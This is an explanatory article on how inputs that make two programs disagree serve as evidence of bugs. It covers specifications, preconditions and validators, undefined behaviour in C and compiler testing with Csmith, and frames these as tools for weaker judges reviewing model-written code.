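# Validity of distinguishing inputs: out-of-spec inputs, undefined behaviour and input validators

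## What a distinguishing input is, and four things it can show

A distinguishing input is one on which two programs for the same task produce different observable behaviour. The programs may print different answers, or one may crash while the other finishes. Compiler testers use such inputs to compare compilers, and contestants in programming competitions use them to make each other's submissions fail. More recently, researchers have used them as evidence about code that language models write.

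In the simplest setting, a judge has two candidate programs for one task and cannot tell by reading them which is right. A critic, who may be a person or a model, studies both programs and gives the judge an input. The judge runs both programs on it and compares their outputs. If the critic offers the input as evidence that a particular program is wrong, the input is called a witness against that program. This method is useful because the judge doesn't need to understand either algorithm. However, an input can make the outputs differ when neither program is wrong, or make the right program look wrong.

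### Why run the code instead of reading it

People are poor at spotting wrong code by eye. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers read short functions, each with an LLM-written assertion about its return value, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about four out of five in both cases. This task was easier than judging a whole program, since an assertion is much shorter and the participants could assume that the function itself was right.

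One assertion from that work shows how a small input can reveal an error that most readers will miss. The function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion compares all pairs but skips those with equal values, when it should skip only the comparison of an element with itself. The list [5, 5] with a threshold of 1 exposes the error, because the two 5s are closer together than 1 but the assertion skips them.

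Models acting as judges have similar trouble. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) gave small Qwen3 models (8 and 14 billion parameters) pairs of solutions, one correct and one subtly buggy. When asked directly, the judge picked the correct solution in 73.4% of pairs, but in only 45.1% of pairs from hard problems, which is no better than guessing. A larger judge would presumably do better, but oversight has to work when the author of the code is more capable than the judge.

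Aly and colleagues also set two conditions for evidence that a judge can use to choose between candidates. It must be independent of the answer under review, and it must differ between the two candidates, because even reliable evidence cannot separate them if it is identical for both. A distinguishing input meets the second condition by definition. It meets the first because the outputs come from running the programs rather than from anyone's account of them.

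Execution can help a weak judge. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to review patches from a stronger coding agent. When shown only the patch, the smallest reviewer accepted all nine patches in one set that left out required behaviour. When given the official test results, two of the six reviewers classified all 122 held-out cases correctly. One patch was supposed to make Django, a web framework, reject any value other than true or false in a certain lookup. The agent's guard checks whether the value is in the pair (True, False), but Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so 1 gets through. The guard looks sensible when read, but running it on 1 shows the error.

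New code has no official tests, however. When Guo and colleagues substituted checks that their own system could produce, the reviewing pipeline caught 76% of defective patches but also rejected 66% of acceptable ones. Most of those false rejections occurred when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the reviewer had to rely on its own judgement. Running the code helped when the result settled whether a patch was correct, but someone still had to supply a check that could settle it.

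Finding a distinguishing input is the critic's job, and it may be hard. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* that only a small fraction of the valid inputs to a contest problem separate right programs from wrong ones. They ran pools of candidate programs on test inputs and selected the candidate that most often agreed with the others. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests led to better selections than 64 random inputs.

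Researchers disagree about whether finding a fault in a program is easier than writing the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, reports from experience that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted hypotheses and checks. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the reverse on contest problems. The best model tested could solve about 48% of the problems, judging by its rating, but could find counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the wrong solutions. The researchers had deliberately picked subtle errors, and the models date from early 2025. Later models do far better on other problem sets, according to *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes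 ARBITER, a model that judges programs and looks for inputs that break them.

The argument for oversight holds either way. It requires that replaying an input take little compute, and a replay means running each of the two programs once. The search for that input can take a lot of compute, because the critic does the searching.

A runnable input also differs from the prose critiques that earlier critics wrote. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used trained models to write such critiques for people assessing model-written code. A judge who reads a critique has to decide whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on code and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of them. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling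 right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the judge took them as testimony and checked less than before. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the result favours criticism that comes with something to check. Elasky and colleagues give a counterexample input as one example.

### The task and its judging tools

Here is a task small enough to follow by hand. *Given an array of at most 100,000 integers sorted in ascending order and a value that occurs in it, return the value's position, counting from 0.*

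This statement is the **specification**, which defines the inputs the task allows and the correct outputs for each. Its **precondition** is the condition an input must meet before the specification constrains the output. Here the array must be sorted, hold at most 100,000 integers, and contain the value. An input that breaks any of these rules is an **out-of-spec**, or invalid, input.

A **validator** is a program that accepts an input only if it meets the precondition. For this task, it would count the integers, compare each with its neighbour and look for the value.

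A **checker** is a program that decides whether an output is right for a given input. If only one output is right, the checker can compare the output it is given with a known answer. But *CodeContests+* (2025), a paper on generating tests for contest problems, estimates that about a quarter of Codeforces problems allow several right outputs. For those problems, the checker has to examine the output itself.

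A **reference solution** is a program that the judge trusts to give a correct output and compares the candidates against. A left-to-right scan that stops at the first match would work here. It is slower than a clever search but much harder to get wrong.

Ma and colleagues call an input valid if it satisfies the constraints in the problem statement. They call a valid input $x$ distinguishing for programs $C_a$ and $C_b$ if $\text{Exec}(C_a, x) \neq \text{Exec}(C_b, x)$, where $\text{Exec}(C, x)$ is the result of running program $C$ on $x$. In the wider usage, a distinguishing input need not be valid, so it can separate two programs without proving anything about either.

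Whether an input is valid depends on the task, and the same code can be defective under one specification and correct under another. Java's library once computed the midpoint of a search by adding two positions and halving the sum. OpenJDK's *Arrays.binarySearch does not work for arrays larger than 1<<30* records that the sum can overflow and turn negative on arrays of more than about a billion elements. This is a bug in a general-purpose library. If a task allows at most 100,000 integers, however, the sum never exceeds 199,998 and cannot overflow, so a critic who submitted a billion-element array to expose the flaw would be using an invalid input.

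### Four inputs on which two searches disagree

All the candidates below use binary search: look at the middle element, discard the half that cannot contain the value, and repeat. Two of them, in C, are correct for every valid input without repeated values:

```c
int exact(int *a, int n, int v) {
    int lo = 0, hi = n - 1;
    while (lo <= hi) {
        int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
        if (a[mid] == v) return mid;
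        if (a[mid] < v) lo = mid + 1; else hi = mid - 1;
    }
    return -1;
}

int leftmost(int *a, int n, int v) {
    int lo = 0, hi = n - 1;
    while (lo < hi) {
        int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
        if (a[mid] < v) lo = mid + 1; else hi = mid;
    }
    return lo;
}
```

`exact` returns as soon as it lands on the value. `leftmost` keeps narrowing until one position remains, which is the first copy of the value. Two more candidates are faulty variants of `exact`. `hasty` uses the loop condition `lo < hi`, so it stops with one element still unexamined. `overrun` starts with `hi = n`, one place too far right, and rounds the midpoint up.

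| Array and value | Outputs | Valid? | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 20, 30], find 30 | `exact` 2, `hasty` −1 | Yes | `hasty` is wrong |
| [30, 20, 40], find 20 | `exact` 1, `leftmost` 0 | No | Nothing about either program |
| [10, 20, 30, 40], find 40 | `exact` 3, `overrun` 3, −1, 4 or something else | Yes | `overrun` is faulty, if the difference appears |
| [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], find 20 | `exact` 2, `leftmost` 1 | Yes | "The position" has two readings |

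A distinguishing input can show **an off-by-one error**. When `hasty` searches [10, 20, 30] for 30, it checks 20, moves right and has only position 2 left. Its loop ends before it checks that position, so it returns −1, meaning "not found". The array is sorted and 30 appears only at position 2, so 2 is the only correct answer. Cases like this make distinguishing inputs attractive because anyone can confirm the result by counting along the array.

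On the **unsorted array** [30, 20, 40], `exact` happens to find 20 on its first check. `leftmost` also finds 20 in the middle, but it goes on to look for an earlier copy and ends at position 0, which holds 30. A judge who looks only at the outputs will reject that answer. Yet `leftmost` is correct on every array the task allows, and it fails here only because it relies on the elements being in order, as the task entitles it to.

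Real specifications contain the same condition. The Open Group's *bsearch*, the POSIX standard's description of a binary search function, makes the calling application responsible for the order of the array. The Java documentation quoted in OpenJDK's *javadoc for java.util.Arrays.binarySearch(Object[],Object) is unclear* calls the results "undefined" if the array is not sorted. In Java, this means only that the library does not guarantee any particular result. The word has a stronger meaning in C, which matters for the next input.

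**A read past the end.** On [10, 20, 30, 40], `overrun` looks at 30, moves right and then reads position 4 of an array whose last position is 3. In C this is undefined behaviour, which means the language standard places no requirement on what the program does. In practice the program may read whatever number is next in memory. If that number is above 40, the search goes back to position 3, the right answer. If it is below 40, the search returns −1, and if it is exactly 40, the search returns 4. The number can change with the compiler and its settings, and the standard also permits other outcomes, including a crash. The input is valid and the fault is real, but the critic may see a difference on one machine that the judge cannot reproduce on another.

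**Repeated values.** On [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], both programs return a position that holds 20. Both are right if "the value's position" means any position where the value occurs, but `exact` is wrong if it means the first. The specification does not settle which meaning applies, and neither would running the programs again. POSIX and Java avoid the problem by addressing it in the text. The Open Group leaves unspecified which of several equal members the function returns, and the documentation that OpenJDK quotes does not guarantee which one the search will find.

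In each case, the judge sees only that two outputs do not match. Deng and colleagues state that such an input shows that the two programs behave differently, but not which one is wrong.

Relying on the reference solution alone to settle the disagreement can make things worse, even when the reference has no bug. On the unsorted array, the reference's left-to-right scan returns 1. This matches `exact`, so the judge rejects `leftmost`, a correct program. On the array with repeated values, the scan also returns 1, but this matches `leftmost`, so the judge rejects `exact`, although the task may well allow its answer. A validator prevents the first mistake by rejecting the unsorted array before any program runs. Preventing the second requires a checker, which nobody can write until someone has decided what "the position" means.

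## Theory: what follows when two programs disagree

In symbols, a specification consists of the precondition $P(x)$ and a relation $R(x, y)$, which is true when $y$ is a right output for $x$. For the search task, if any matching position will do, $R(x, y)$ is true when position $y$ holds the value. A program $A$ is correct if, for every input $x$,

$$P(x) \Rightarrow \big(A \text{ halts on } x \text{ and } R(x, A(x))\big).$$

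To prove $A$ wrong, a critic needs one input that makes the left side true and the right side false.

This way of writing specifications goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Hoare wrote $P\{Q\}R$ to mean that if $P$ is true before program $Q$ starts, $R$ will be true when $Q$ finishes. He called the conditions in $P$ "preconditions of successful use".

Hoare's notation covers only runs that finish, and his example shows why the formula above also requires halting. The program divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction. Hoare proves, with no precondition, that when it finishes, the remainder is smaller than $y$ and the remainder plus $y$ times the quotient equals $x$. If $y$ is 0, the loop subtracts 0 forever, but the theorem still holds because it concerns only the state after the loop ends. Whether the endless run is a fault in the program depends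 on whether the task allows division by 0.

### The possible cases

Suppose $A(x) \neq B(x)$, where a crash or an endless run counts as an output that is never correct. What this implies depends on whether $P(x)$ is true and on how many outputs are correct for $x$.

If $P(x)$ is false, we can't infer from the disagreement whether either program is correct. An implication with a false left side is true whatever is on the right, so any behaviour at $x$ is compatible with correctness, including the reference solution's. *Certifying Algorithms* gives this as the standard interpretation, under which the program "may do anything" on such an input.

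If $P(x)$ is true and exactly one output is right, one or both of the programs must be wrong, because their outputs differ. To find out which, the judge needs a reference solution's output or a checker that can evaluate $R(x, A(x))$ and $R(x, B(x))$. For the search task, the checker only has to test the position that the program returned.

If $P(x)$ is true and several outputs are right, both programs may be correct. A checker can still determine whether each output is right. A reference solution can only confirm outputs that match its own, because an output that differs may also be right.

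A badly written specification can also allow an input that has no correct output. For example, the search task would have this flaw if it allowed values missing from the array but still required a position that holds the value. Every program fails on such an input, and the task's author is at fault.

If several programs return $d$ different outputs on a valid input that has $k$ right outputs, at least $d - k$ of those outputs are wrong. When two programs disagree, $d$ is 2, so the disagreement alone proves a fault only when $k$ is 0 or 1. For example, if a program may return any position of 20 in the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], there are three right outputs, and counting alone proves a fault only when programs return at least four different outputs.

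Agreement between two candidates proves even less. If $A(x) = B(x)$ on a valid input, both are right or both are wrong, and the match doesn't indicate which. Two programs with the same early-stopping loop as `hasty` will both wrongly return −1 when they search [10, 20, 30] for 30. If the value is 20 instead, `hasty` and `exact` both correctly return 1, but `hasty` is still faulty. Even agreement on every valid input would establish only that the two compute the same function on those inputs, and it could be the wrong function. Hoare described how programmers try a program on a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believe that it will always work. Comparing two candidates can lead to the same mistake, with the added risk that nobody has checked the outputs against a correct answer.

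The formula for correctness has the form of an ordinary mathematical claim, and a witness has the form of a counterexample. The number 2 refutes "every prime is odd", but 4 does not, because it is not prime. Sinha and colleagues built REFUTE, their benchmark of wrong contest solutions, on the definition that a counterexample must meet a claim's hypotheses and make its proposition false. For code, the hypotheses are the input format and constraints in the problem statement, and the proposition is that the program solves the problem. A validator script checks the hypotheses, and then the benchmark compares the program's output with that of a correct solution. This comparison is sound only when each input has exactly one correct output, so Sinha and colleagues removed the 152 of their 647 problems that allow several correct outputs or need an interactive grader.

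### Who is responsible for a bad input

The logic does not determine who made the mistake when $P(x)$ is false. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, answers this with the example of a Paris courier service. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension over 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. A client who hands over a 10-kilogram parcel cannot complain if it never arrives. In software, Meyer says, a violated precondition is a bug in the caller, and a violated postcondition (the condition on the result) is a bug in the called routine.

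A critic who chooses an input acts as the caller, so if the critic passes `leftmost` an unsorted array and it returns a wrong position, the critic made the error.

The contract protects the critic too. Under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule, a client who has met the stated obligations is entitled to the result, and nobody may add further conditions. The search task allows negative integers, so the author of a program that fails on them cannot reply that realistic arrays contain only positive ones. If the author thinks the task should exclude negative numbers, they should argue for changing the specification before anyone submits a witness.

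Meyer also argued that a routine should not test its own precondition. He opposed "defensive programming", the advice to put as many checks as possible into every module, because he thought redundant checks add code and therefore more places for bugs. In his scheme, a condition belongs either in the precondition or in the body of the routine as a case to handle, but never both. On this view, a binary search that detects unsorted arrays is no more correct than one that doesn't. It would also be far slower. On the largest allowed array, `exact` examines at most 17 elements, while a check for sortedness has to compare 99,999 neighbouring pairs.

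Something still has to catch bad calls, at least during development. In Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed around contracts, the programmer writes the precondition next to the routine, and the system can test it at every call. By default, it tests only preconditions because, Meyer argues, a released library can usually be trusted to some extent, while the new code calling it may be full of bugs. A validator checks inputs for a judge in the same way, since the judge has more reason to trust the task's tools than an input a critic has just invented.

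This division of blame applies only between software modules. The Eiffel tutorial from Eiffel Software warns that contracts are not a way to handle erroneous user input, which calls for ordinary tests in the code. A program that must cope with whatever people type has a very wide precondition, and its correct outputs include error messages, so nonsense input can be valid evidence of a bug in it. Meyer treats the choice between a demanding precondition and a tolerant one as a practical decision about who should do which work. Once someone has made that choice, both the programmer and anyone criticising the program must follow it.

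### When one program may replace another

Hoare observed that it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. Meyer's rule for subcontracting is more general. A replacement may accept more inputs than the original contract required, and it may guarantee more about the result, but it may not do the reverse of either. Computer scientists call this relation **refinement**. A specification $(P', R')$ refines $(P, R)$ if, for every $x$ and $y$,

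$$P(x) \Rightarrow P'(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(P(x) \wedge R'(x, y)\big) \Rightarrow R(x, y).$$

Eiffel's syntax ensures that a programmer who redefines an inherited routine can only weaken its precondition and only strengthen its postcondition. The language joins any new precondition to the old one with "or", and any new postcondition to the old one with "and".

Neither half of the definition restricts behaviour where $P$ is false, so a replacement may do anything there. C compilers use the same freedom for runs with undefined behaviour. Suppose a programmer replaces a left-to-right scan with `leftmost`. Under the search task, the change is legitimate even though the two programs disagree on [30, 20, 40]. If callers were relying on a wider specification that allowed unsorted arrays, the same change breaks their code, and [30, 20, 40] is a witness against it. The programs and the input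 are the same in both cases, so a judge can tell the cases apart only by knowing which specification was in force.

The definition also shows when a critic may reuse an old witness. If $x$ is a witness against $A$ under one specification, it remains one under any refinement of that specification, because $x$ is still allowed and the output is still wrong. If the specification is relaxed, $x$ may no longer be a witness. For example, the cap on array length ruled out the billion-element witness against Java's old binary search.

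A precondition can concern the machine as well as the input. Hoare gives a toy arithmetic in which the only integers are 0 to 3. The sum of 2 and 3 is 3 if the machine caps results at the largest value, 1 if it wraps round, and nonexistent if overflow stops the program from completing the addition. All three versions satisfy his basic axioms for integers. Hoare wanted programmers to list whichever version a program relies on among its preconditions. A critic who runs the program on a machine with different arithmetic has then broken a precondition, even if the input is valid.

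### Preconditions that are harder than the task

A validator for the search task can check its input by reading the array once. Other preconditions are much harder to check. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) studies yes/no questions that come with a promise about the input, which is a precondition. A solver must halt and answer correctly whenever the promise is true. Otherwise, any answer is allowed.

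A yes/no question has a single right answer, so all correct solvers agree on every input that satisfies the promise. On any other input, their answers can differ. If two solvers disagree, at least one of them is faulty or the input breaks the promise.

Even and colleagues were interested in code-breaking, where a program receives a public key and an encrypted message and has to recover the original. The promise is that the key was generated properly and that the message really is an encryption under it. A program that recovers every genuine message makes the code useless, even if it produces "garbage" for fake ones. A judge who tested the program on random strings would see garbage and might conclude that the code was safe.

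Goldreich (2005), in *On Promise Problems*, argues that every decision problem is really a promise problem, and that people overlook the promise when it is easy to check. Many textbook problems begin "given a planar graph", meaning a network that one can draw on paper without crossing lines. Programs can recognise planar graphs quickly, so it matters little whether the precondition is stated carefully. But nobody knows a fast general test for Hamiltonian graphs, which have a round trip that visits every point exactly once. If a problem begins "given a Hamiltonian graph", one could remove the promise by making "no" the right answer for every other graph. Goldreich points out that this may drastically change the problem's difficulty, since a solver would then have to recognise Hamiltonian graphs as well as answer the original question.

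Mehlhorn gives an extreme example of a precondition that no validator can decide for every input. The solver receives the description of a Turing machine, an idealised computer program, that halts when started on an empty input, and must return the result of running it. This is easy, because the solver just runs the machine. But a validator would have to decide whether the machine halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every machine.

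### Attaching a proof that the input is valid

The critic chose the input, so it may know why the input is valid and can attach a proof for the validator to check. For a Hamiltonian graph, the proof is a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once. For Mehlhorn's task, it is the number of steps after which the machine halts, which the validator checks by running the machine for that many steps. For the code-breaking task, it is the secret from which the key was generated, together with the original message. The judge must hide the proof from the programs under test, because in the code-breaking task it contains the answer.

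"A solution exists" is a common precondition of this kind. Goldreich considers it natural to state search problems this way, so that nothing is required of a solver's output when the input has no solution. The critic can attach a solution, and the validator checks it with the same test that the checker applies to a program's output.

"The solution is unique" is harder, because a proof has to rule out every other candidate. Satisfiability gives a small example. The task is to take a formula that has exactly one satisfying assignment (one choice of true or false for each variable that makes the whole formula true) and return that assignment. Consider the formula

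$$F = (a \vee b) \wedge (\neg a \vee b) \wedge (\neg b \vee c).$$

The first two clauses force $b$ to be true whatever $a$ is, and the third then forces $c$ to be true. Nothing constrains $a$, so $F$ has two satisfying assignments and is out-of-spec.

Two programs, `first` and `parity`, are both correct for this task. `first` tries the assignments in order, starting from all false, and returns the first that works. `parity` counts, for each variable, the satisfying assignments in which that variable is true, and sets the variable to true if the count is odd. When there is only one satisfying assignment, every count is 0 or 1, so `parity` returns that assignment.

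On $F$, `first` returns $a$ false, $b$ true, $c$ true, which satisfies the formula. For `parity` the counts are 1, 2 and 2, so it returns $a$ true, $b$ false, $c$ false, which violates the second clause. A judge who tests both outputs against the formula will find that only `first` satisfies it, and will reject `parity`. The critic could even have attached a satisfying assignment as supposed proof that $F$ is a valid input, but this proves only that a solution exists, and the task requires exactly one.

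Producing the other satisfying assignment, in which all three variables are true, is a short defence of `parity`, because two different solutions prove that the input is invalid.

If the critic adds the clause $(\neg a \vee \neg c)$, then $a$ must be false, which leaves only one satisfying assignment, and both programs return it. The proof that this assignment is unique is short because the clauses force $b$, then $c$, then $a$. A validator could also try all eight assignments. With 100 variables there would be more than $10^{30}$ of them, and there may be no such chain of forced values.

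No short proof of uniqueness is known in general, and a simple construction shows why one would be surprising. Take any formula $\varphi$ with variables $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, add a new variable $z$, and form

$$\psi = (z \wedge x_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge x_n) \vee (\neg z \wedge \varphi).$$

Setting every variable to true satisfies $\psi$. Any other satisfying assignment must make $z$ false and satisfy $\varphi$. So $\psi$ has exactly one satisfying assignment precisely when $\varphi$ has none. If every uniquely satisfiable formula had a short, quickly checkable proof of uniqueness, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short, quickly checkable proof that it is unsatisfiable. That would mean NP = coNP, which Even and colleagues considered unlikely.

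Uniqueness at least has short disproofs. Even and colleagues give a promise that can lack both short proofs and short disproofs. The input is two formulas, the promise is that exactly one is satisfiable, and the question is whether it is the first. To prove an input valid, the critic must show that one of the formulas is unsatisfiable, and no short general proof of that is known. If both formulas are unsatisfiable, the input is invalid, but the defender has the same difficulty proving it. Goldreich notes more generally that an input that violates a promise need not have a short proof of the violation.

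The defender's evidence can also come from the program itself. Mehlhorn calls a program certifying if it returns either an output with a proof that the output is correct, or a proof that the input violated the precondition. On [30, 20, 40], a certifying search could return positions 0 and 1 to prove that the list isn't sorted, since 30 comes before 20. An ordinary binary search can miss such a pair because it looks at only a few elements, and Meyer would object to making it check its own precondition.

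### The two errors of a validator

Let $P$ now also stand for the set of valid inputs, and let $V$ be the set of inputs that a validator accepts. The validator can go wrong in two ways:

$$\text{false acceptances} = V \setminus P, \qquad \text{false rejections} = P \setminus V.$$

A validator for the search task that checks the length and looks for the value, but doesn't check the order, accepts [30, 20, 40]. This false acceptance harms the author of a correct program, because `leftmost` now loses to an input it never had to handle. A validator that requires each element to be strictly greater than the one before it rejects every array with repeated values, although the task allows them. This false rejection harms the critic, who may have found a real bug that appears only when values repeat, and anyone who later uses the faulty program.

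Neither error rate means much without the other, because a validator can avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every input, or all false rejections by accepting every input. The size of $V \setminus P$, the set of wrongly accepted inputs, can also mislead, because a critic doesn't draw inputs at random. A single input from this set on which the programs disagree is enough to make a correct program look wrong.

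When $P$ is too hard to decide, the judge has to choose whether errors will hurt critics or defenders. For the unique-solution task, the validator can require a proof of uniqueness. If it checks proofs correctly, it will never accept an invalid input, but it will reject every valid witness for which the critic cannot prove uniqueness. Alternatively, the judge can presume the input valid unless the defender produces a second solution. This rule never rejects a valid witness, but a correct program loses whenever a second solution exists and its defender fails to find it.

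## Undefined behaviour: language rules and the evidence from compiler testing

The formula for correctness in the previous section treats $A(x)$ as a single output. In C and C++ that can be wrong, because the language standards sometimes permit several behaviours for one program and one input. Let $\text{Beh}(A, x)$ be the set of behaviours that the standard permits when $A$ runs on $x$. Then $A$ is correct if, for every input $x$,

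$$P(x) \Rightarrow \text{every } b \in \text{Beh}(A, x) \text{ halts and satisfies } R(x, b).$$

The number of behaviours allowed depends on which rule of the language applies. Implementation-defined behaviour leaves a choice to the compiler, whose makers must document it. For example, an `int` has 32 bits on desktop machines and 16 on some small embedded chips. Once the judge knows the compiler and the machine, only one behaviour is allowed.

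Unspecified behaviour also leaves a choice to the compiler, but the choice need not be documented or consistent. In the call `f(next(), next())`, the compiler may evaluate either argument first, so if `next` returns 1 and then 2, `f` may receive (1, 2) or (2, 1). A program that contains unspecified behaviour can still be correct under the *Conformance* clause of the 1999 C standard (C99). By the formula above, a program with this call is correct if both orders lead to a right output.

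The standard places no requirement on a program with undefined behaviour, so it allows every possible behaviour. C99 has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, 52 of unspecified behaviour and 114 of implementation-defined behaviour (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*).

Three kinds of undefined behaviour matter most here. The first is signed overflow. A 32-bit `int` holds values up to 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that value is undefined, whereas the language requires an unsigned integer at its maximum to wrap round to 0. The second is reading outside an array, as `overrun` does. The third is reading a local variable that the program never set. In practice, such a read may return whatever the memory last held, and two reads of the same variable may give different values.

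C++26 reclassifies most reads of uninitialised local variables from undefined behaviour to erroneous behaviour. *General principles*, a chapter of the C++ draft standard, allows the compiler to issue a warning or stop the program in cases of erroneous behaviour.

### How an optimiser deletes a check

This function adds a bonus of 100 to a score. Its author wanted to return the largest `int` if the sum would overflow.

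```c
int add_bonus(int score) {
    if (score + 100 < score) return INT_MAX;
    return score + 100;
}
```

The author expected an overflowing sum to wrap round to a large negative number, which would make the comparison true. An optimising compiler can reason differently:

1. If `score + 100` overflows, the behaviour is undefined, so any machine code is acceptable for that score.
2. The compiler therefore only has to produce correct code for scores where the sum does not overflow.
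3. For all of those, `score + 100` is greater than `score`, so the comparison is false.
4. The first `return` can never run, so the compiler removes it along with the comparison.

The remaining code is `return score + 100`. For a score of 2,147,483,600, a build without optimisation will usually return 2,147,483,647, and an optimised build will usually return −2,147,483,596. The standard allows both results. The check is at fault because it performs the overflow it is supposed to detect. Comparing `score` with `INT_MAX - 100` avoids that overflow.

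Yang and colleagues found that versions of GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler evaluated `(x+1)>x` as true for every `x`, while also evaluating `INT_MAX+1` as the most negative integer. They also report a case from Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted code inside a sandbox. After routine refactoring, Native Client's own code shifted 1 left by 32 places on a platform with 32-bit integers. This shift is undefined behaviour, and the compiler reduced one of the sandbox's safety checks to an instruction that did nothing.

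### Whether the undefined behaviour counts against a program

Suppose the search task has no limit on the length of the array, and the input is a sorted array of 1,073,741,825 different integers (about four gigabytes) with the last one as the target. `exact` computes its midpoint as `(lo + hi) / 2`. After 30 steps, `lo` and `hi` are both 1,073,741,824, and their sum is one more than the largest 32-bit `int`.

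A simple build will usually wrap the sum to −2,147,483,648, halve it, and try to read memory about four gigabytes before the array, which will probably crash the program. But a compiler that has deduced that neither position is negative may implement the halving as an unsigned shift, which turns the same bits into 1,073,741,824, the correct position. `exact` then returns the correct answer, and a judge who compares its output with a correct program's will see no difference.

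The program is still defective. The formula fails because the input is valid and the permitted behaviours include wrong ones. A critic can establish this without a second program by showing that the input is valid and that the program performs an undefined operation when run on it. Matching outputs don't show that the program is correct, since the next compiler release may produce the crash.

With the limit of 100,000 elements restored, no valid input can make the sum overflow, so the same line of code is correct. The language rules support this reading, because under *General principles* the compiler's freedom depends on both the program and the input it runs on. An undefined operation that occurs only with a billion-element array does not affect what the program must do with ten elements.

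This verdict also depends on the width of `int`. On a chip where `int` has 16 bits, its largest value is 32,767. An array of 30,000 elements is within that limit, but a search near its end adds two positions of almost 30,000 and overflows. A task meant to allow this midpoint calculation must therefore state or imply that `int` has 32 bits.

If the undefined behaviour is in the reference solution, the comparison is worthless. Here is the left-to-right scan with one omission:

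```c
int scan(int *a, int v) {
    int i;
    while (a[i] != v) i++;
    return i;
}
```

The reference scan never sets `i` to 0. If the memory happens to hold 0, the scan passes every test its author tries. On another build `i` might start at 2, and a search for 20 in [10, 20, 30] would start after the only 20 and read past the end of the array. A correct candidate that returns 1 could then be marked wrong for disagreeing with a meaningless answer. Agreement with the reference doesn't show that a candidate is correct either, because the standard would have permitted the reference to return any other number. The judge should run the reference under the same checks as the candidates before storing its outputs as expected answers, since a file of stored answers doesn't record how the program computed them.

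### When the input is itself a program

Compiler testers have dealt with this problem for decades. According to *MLIR-Smith* (2026), which describes a random program generator for compiler pipelines, people have tested compilers with random programs for more than half a century. In compiler testing, the two programs being compared are compilers, and the input is a C program. The tester compiles it with both, runs the two executables and compares their output. The comparison is valid only if the C program has a single meaning. If it relies on undefined behaviour, both compilers may be right whatever the executables print. *Solsmith* (2025), which describes a test generator for Solidity compilers, also notes that when a test program contains undefined behaviour, an unexpected output does not show whether the compiler has a bug.

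*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL ranked generated tests on seven levels. These ranged from random characters, through programs with correct syntax and types, up to programs that also follow the standard when they run and resemble real code. At the fifth level, most programs compiled and ran, but many divided by zero.

Preventing every such violation in advance would have excluded some valid C programs, so McKeeman's team let the generator produce bad programs and examined them afterwards. Whenever two compilers disagreed, the system generated the same program again with every arithmetic operator replaced by a function call. For example, the call that replaced the shift `a << b` first checked whether `b` was in range. If any check failed, the system discarded the test. This saved computation because the checks ran only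 on the few tests that produced a difference. However, the substitution covered only arithmetic, and a program could also break the standard by misusing memory.

Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach with Csmith, a generator designed to produce only programs with one meaning. It builds each program piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a grammar for part of C. Before keeping a piece, it analyses which variables the new code may read or write and where each pointer may point. If the piece could dereference an invalid pointer, or change a variable twice with no fixed order between the changes, Csmith discards it and tries another.

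Loops complicate this, because code added later can make earlier code unsafe. Suppose a loop begins by storing 3 through a pointer `p`, and Csmith then adds a line at the end that sets `p` to null. The first iteration is safe, but the second stores through a null pointer. When Csmith finishes generating a loop, it analyses the whole program again and deletes code from the end of the loop until the program is safe.

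Some undefined behaviour depends on values known only at run time, so Csmith adds checks to the code it generates. It wraps arithmetic in functions that avoid overflow and forces array indices into range. Such checks are hard to get right. Yang and colleagues found that several existing safe-arithmetic libraries performed undefined operations while checking for them.

Each Csmith program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. If the checksum changes with the compiler or its settings, there is a compiler bug. Over three years the Csmith team reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Developers fixed most of the GCC and LLVM bugs and gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest, release-blocking priority. These fixes are evidence that the test programs didn't rely on undefined behaviour, because compiler developers have good reason to dismiss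 reports that do.

To keep the guarantee, Csmith did not generate strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so it could not find bugs that need them. Its programs could still contain implementation-defined behaviour, because the team thought realistic C could not do without it. The team therefore compared compilers only within groups of targets that made the same choices, such as the width of `int`.

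A generator that is supposed to produce only valid programs can also have bugs. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) reports that development versions of Csmith sometimes generated undefined programs that "compiled and ran fine". Ordinary test runs would not have revealed the mistake, but Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs, detected it, and the Csmith team fixed the generator.

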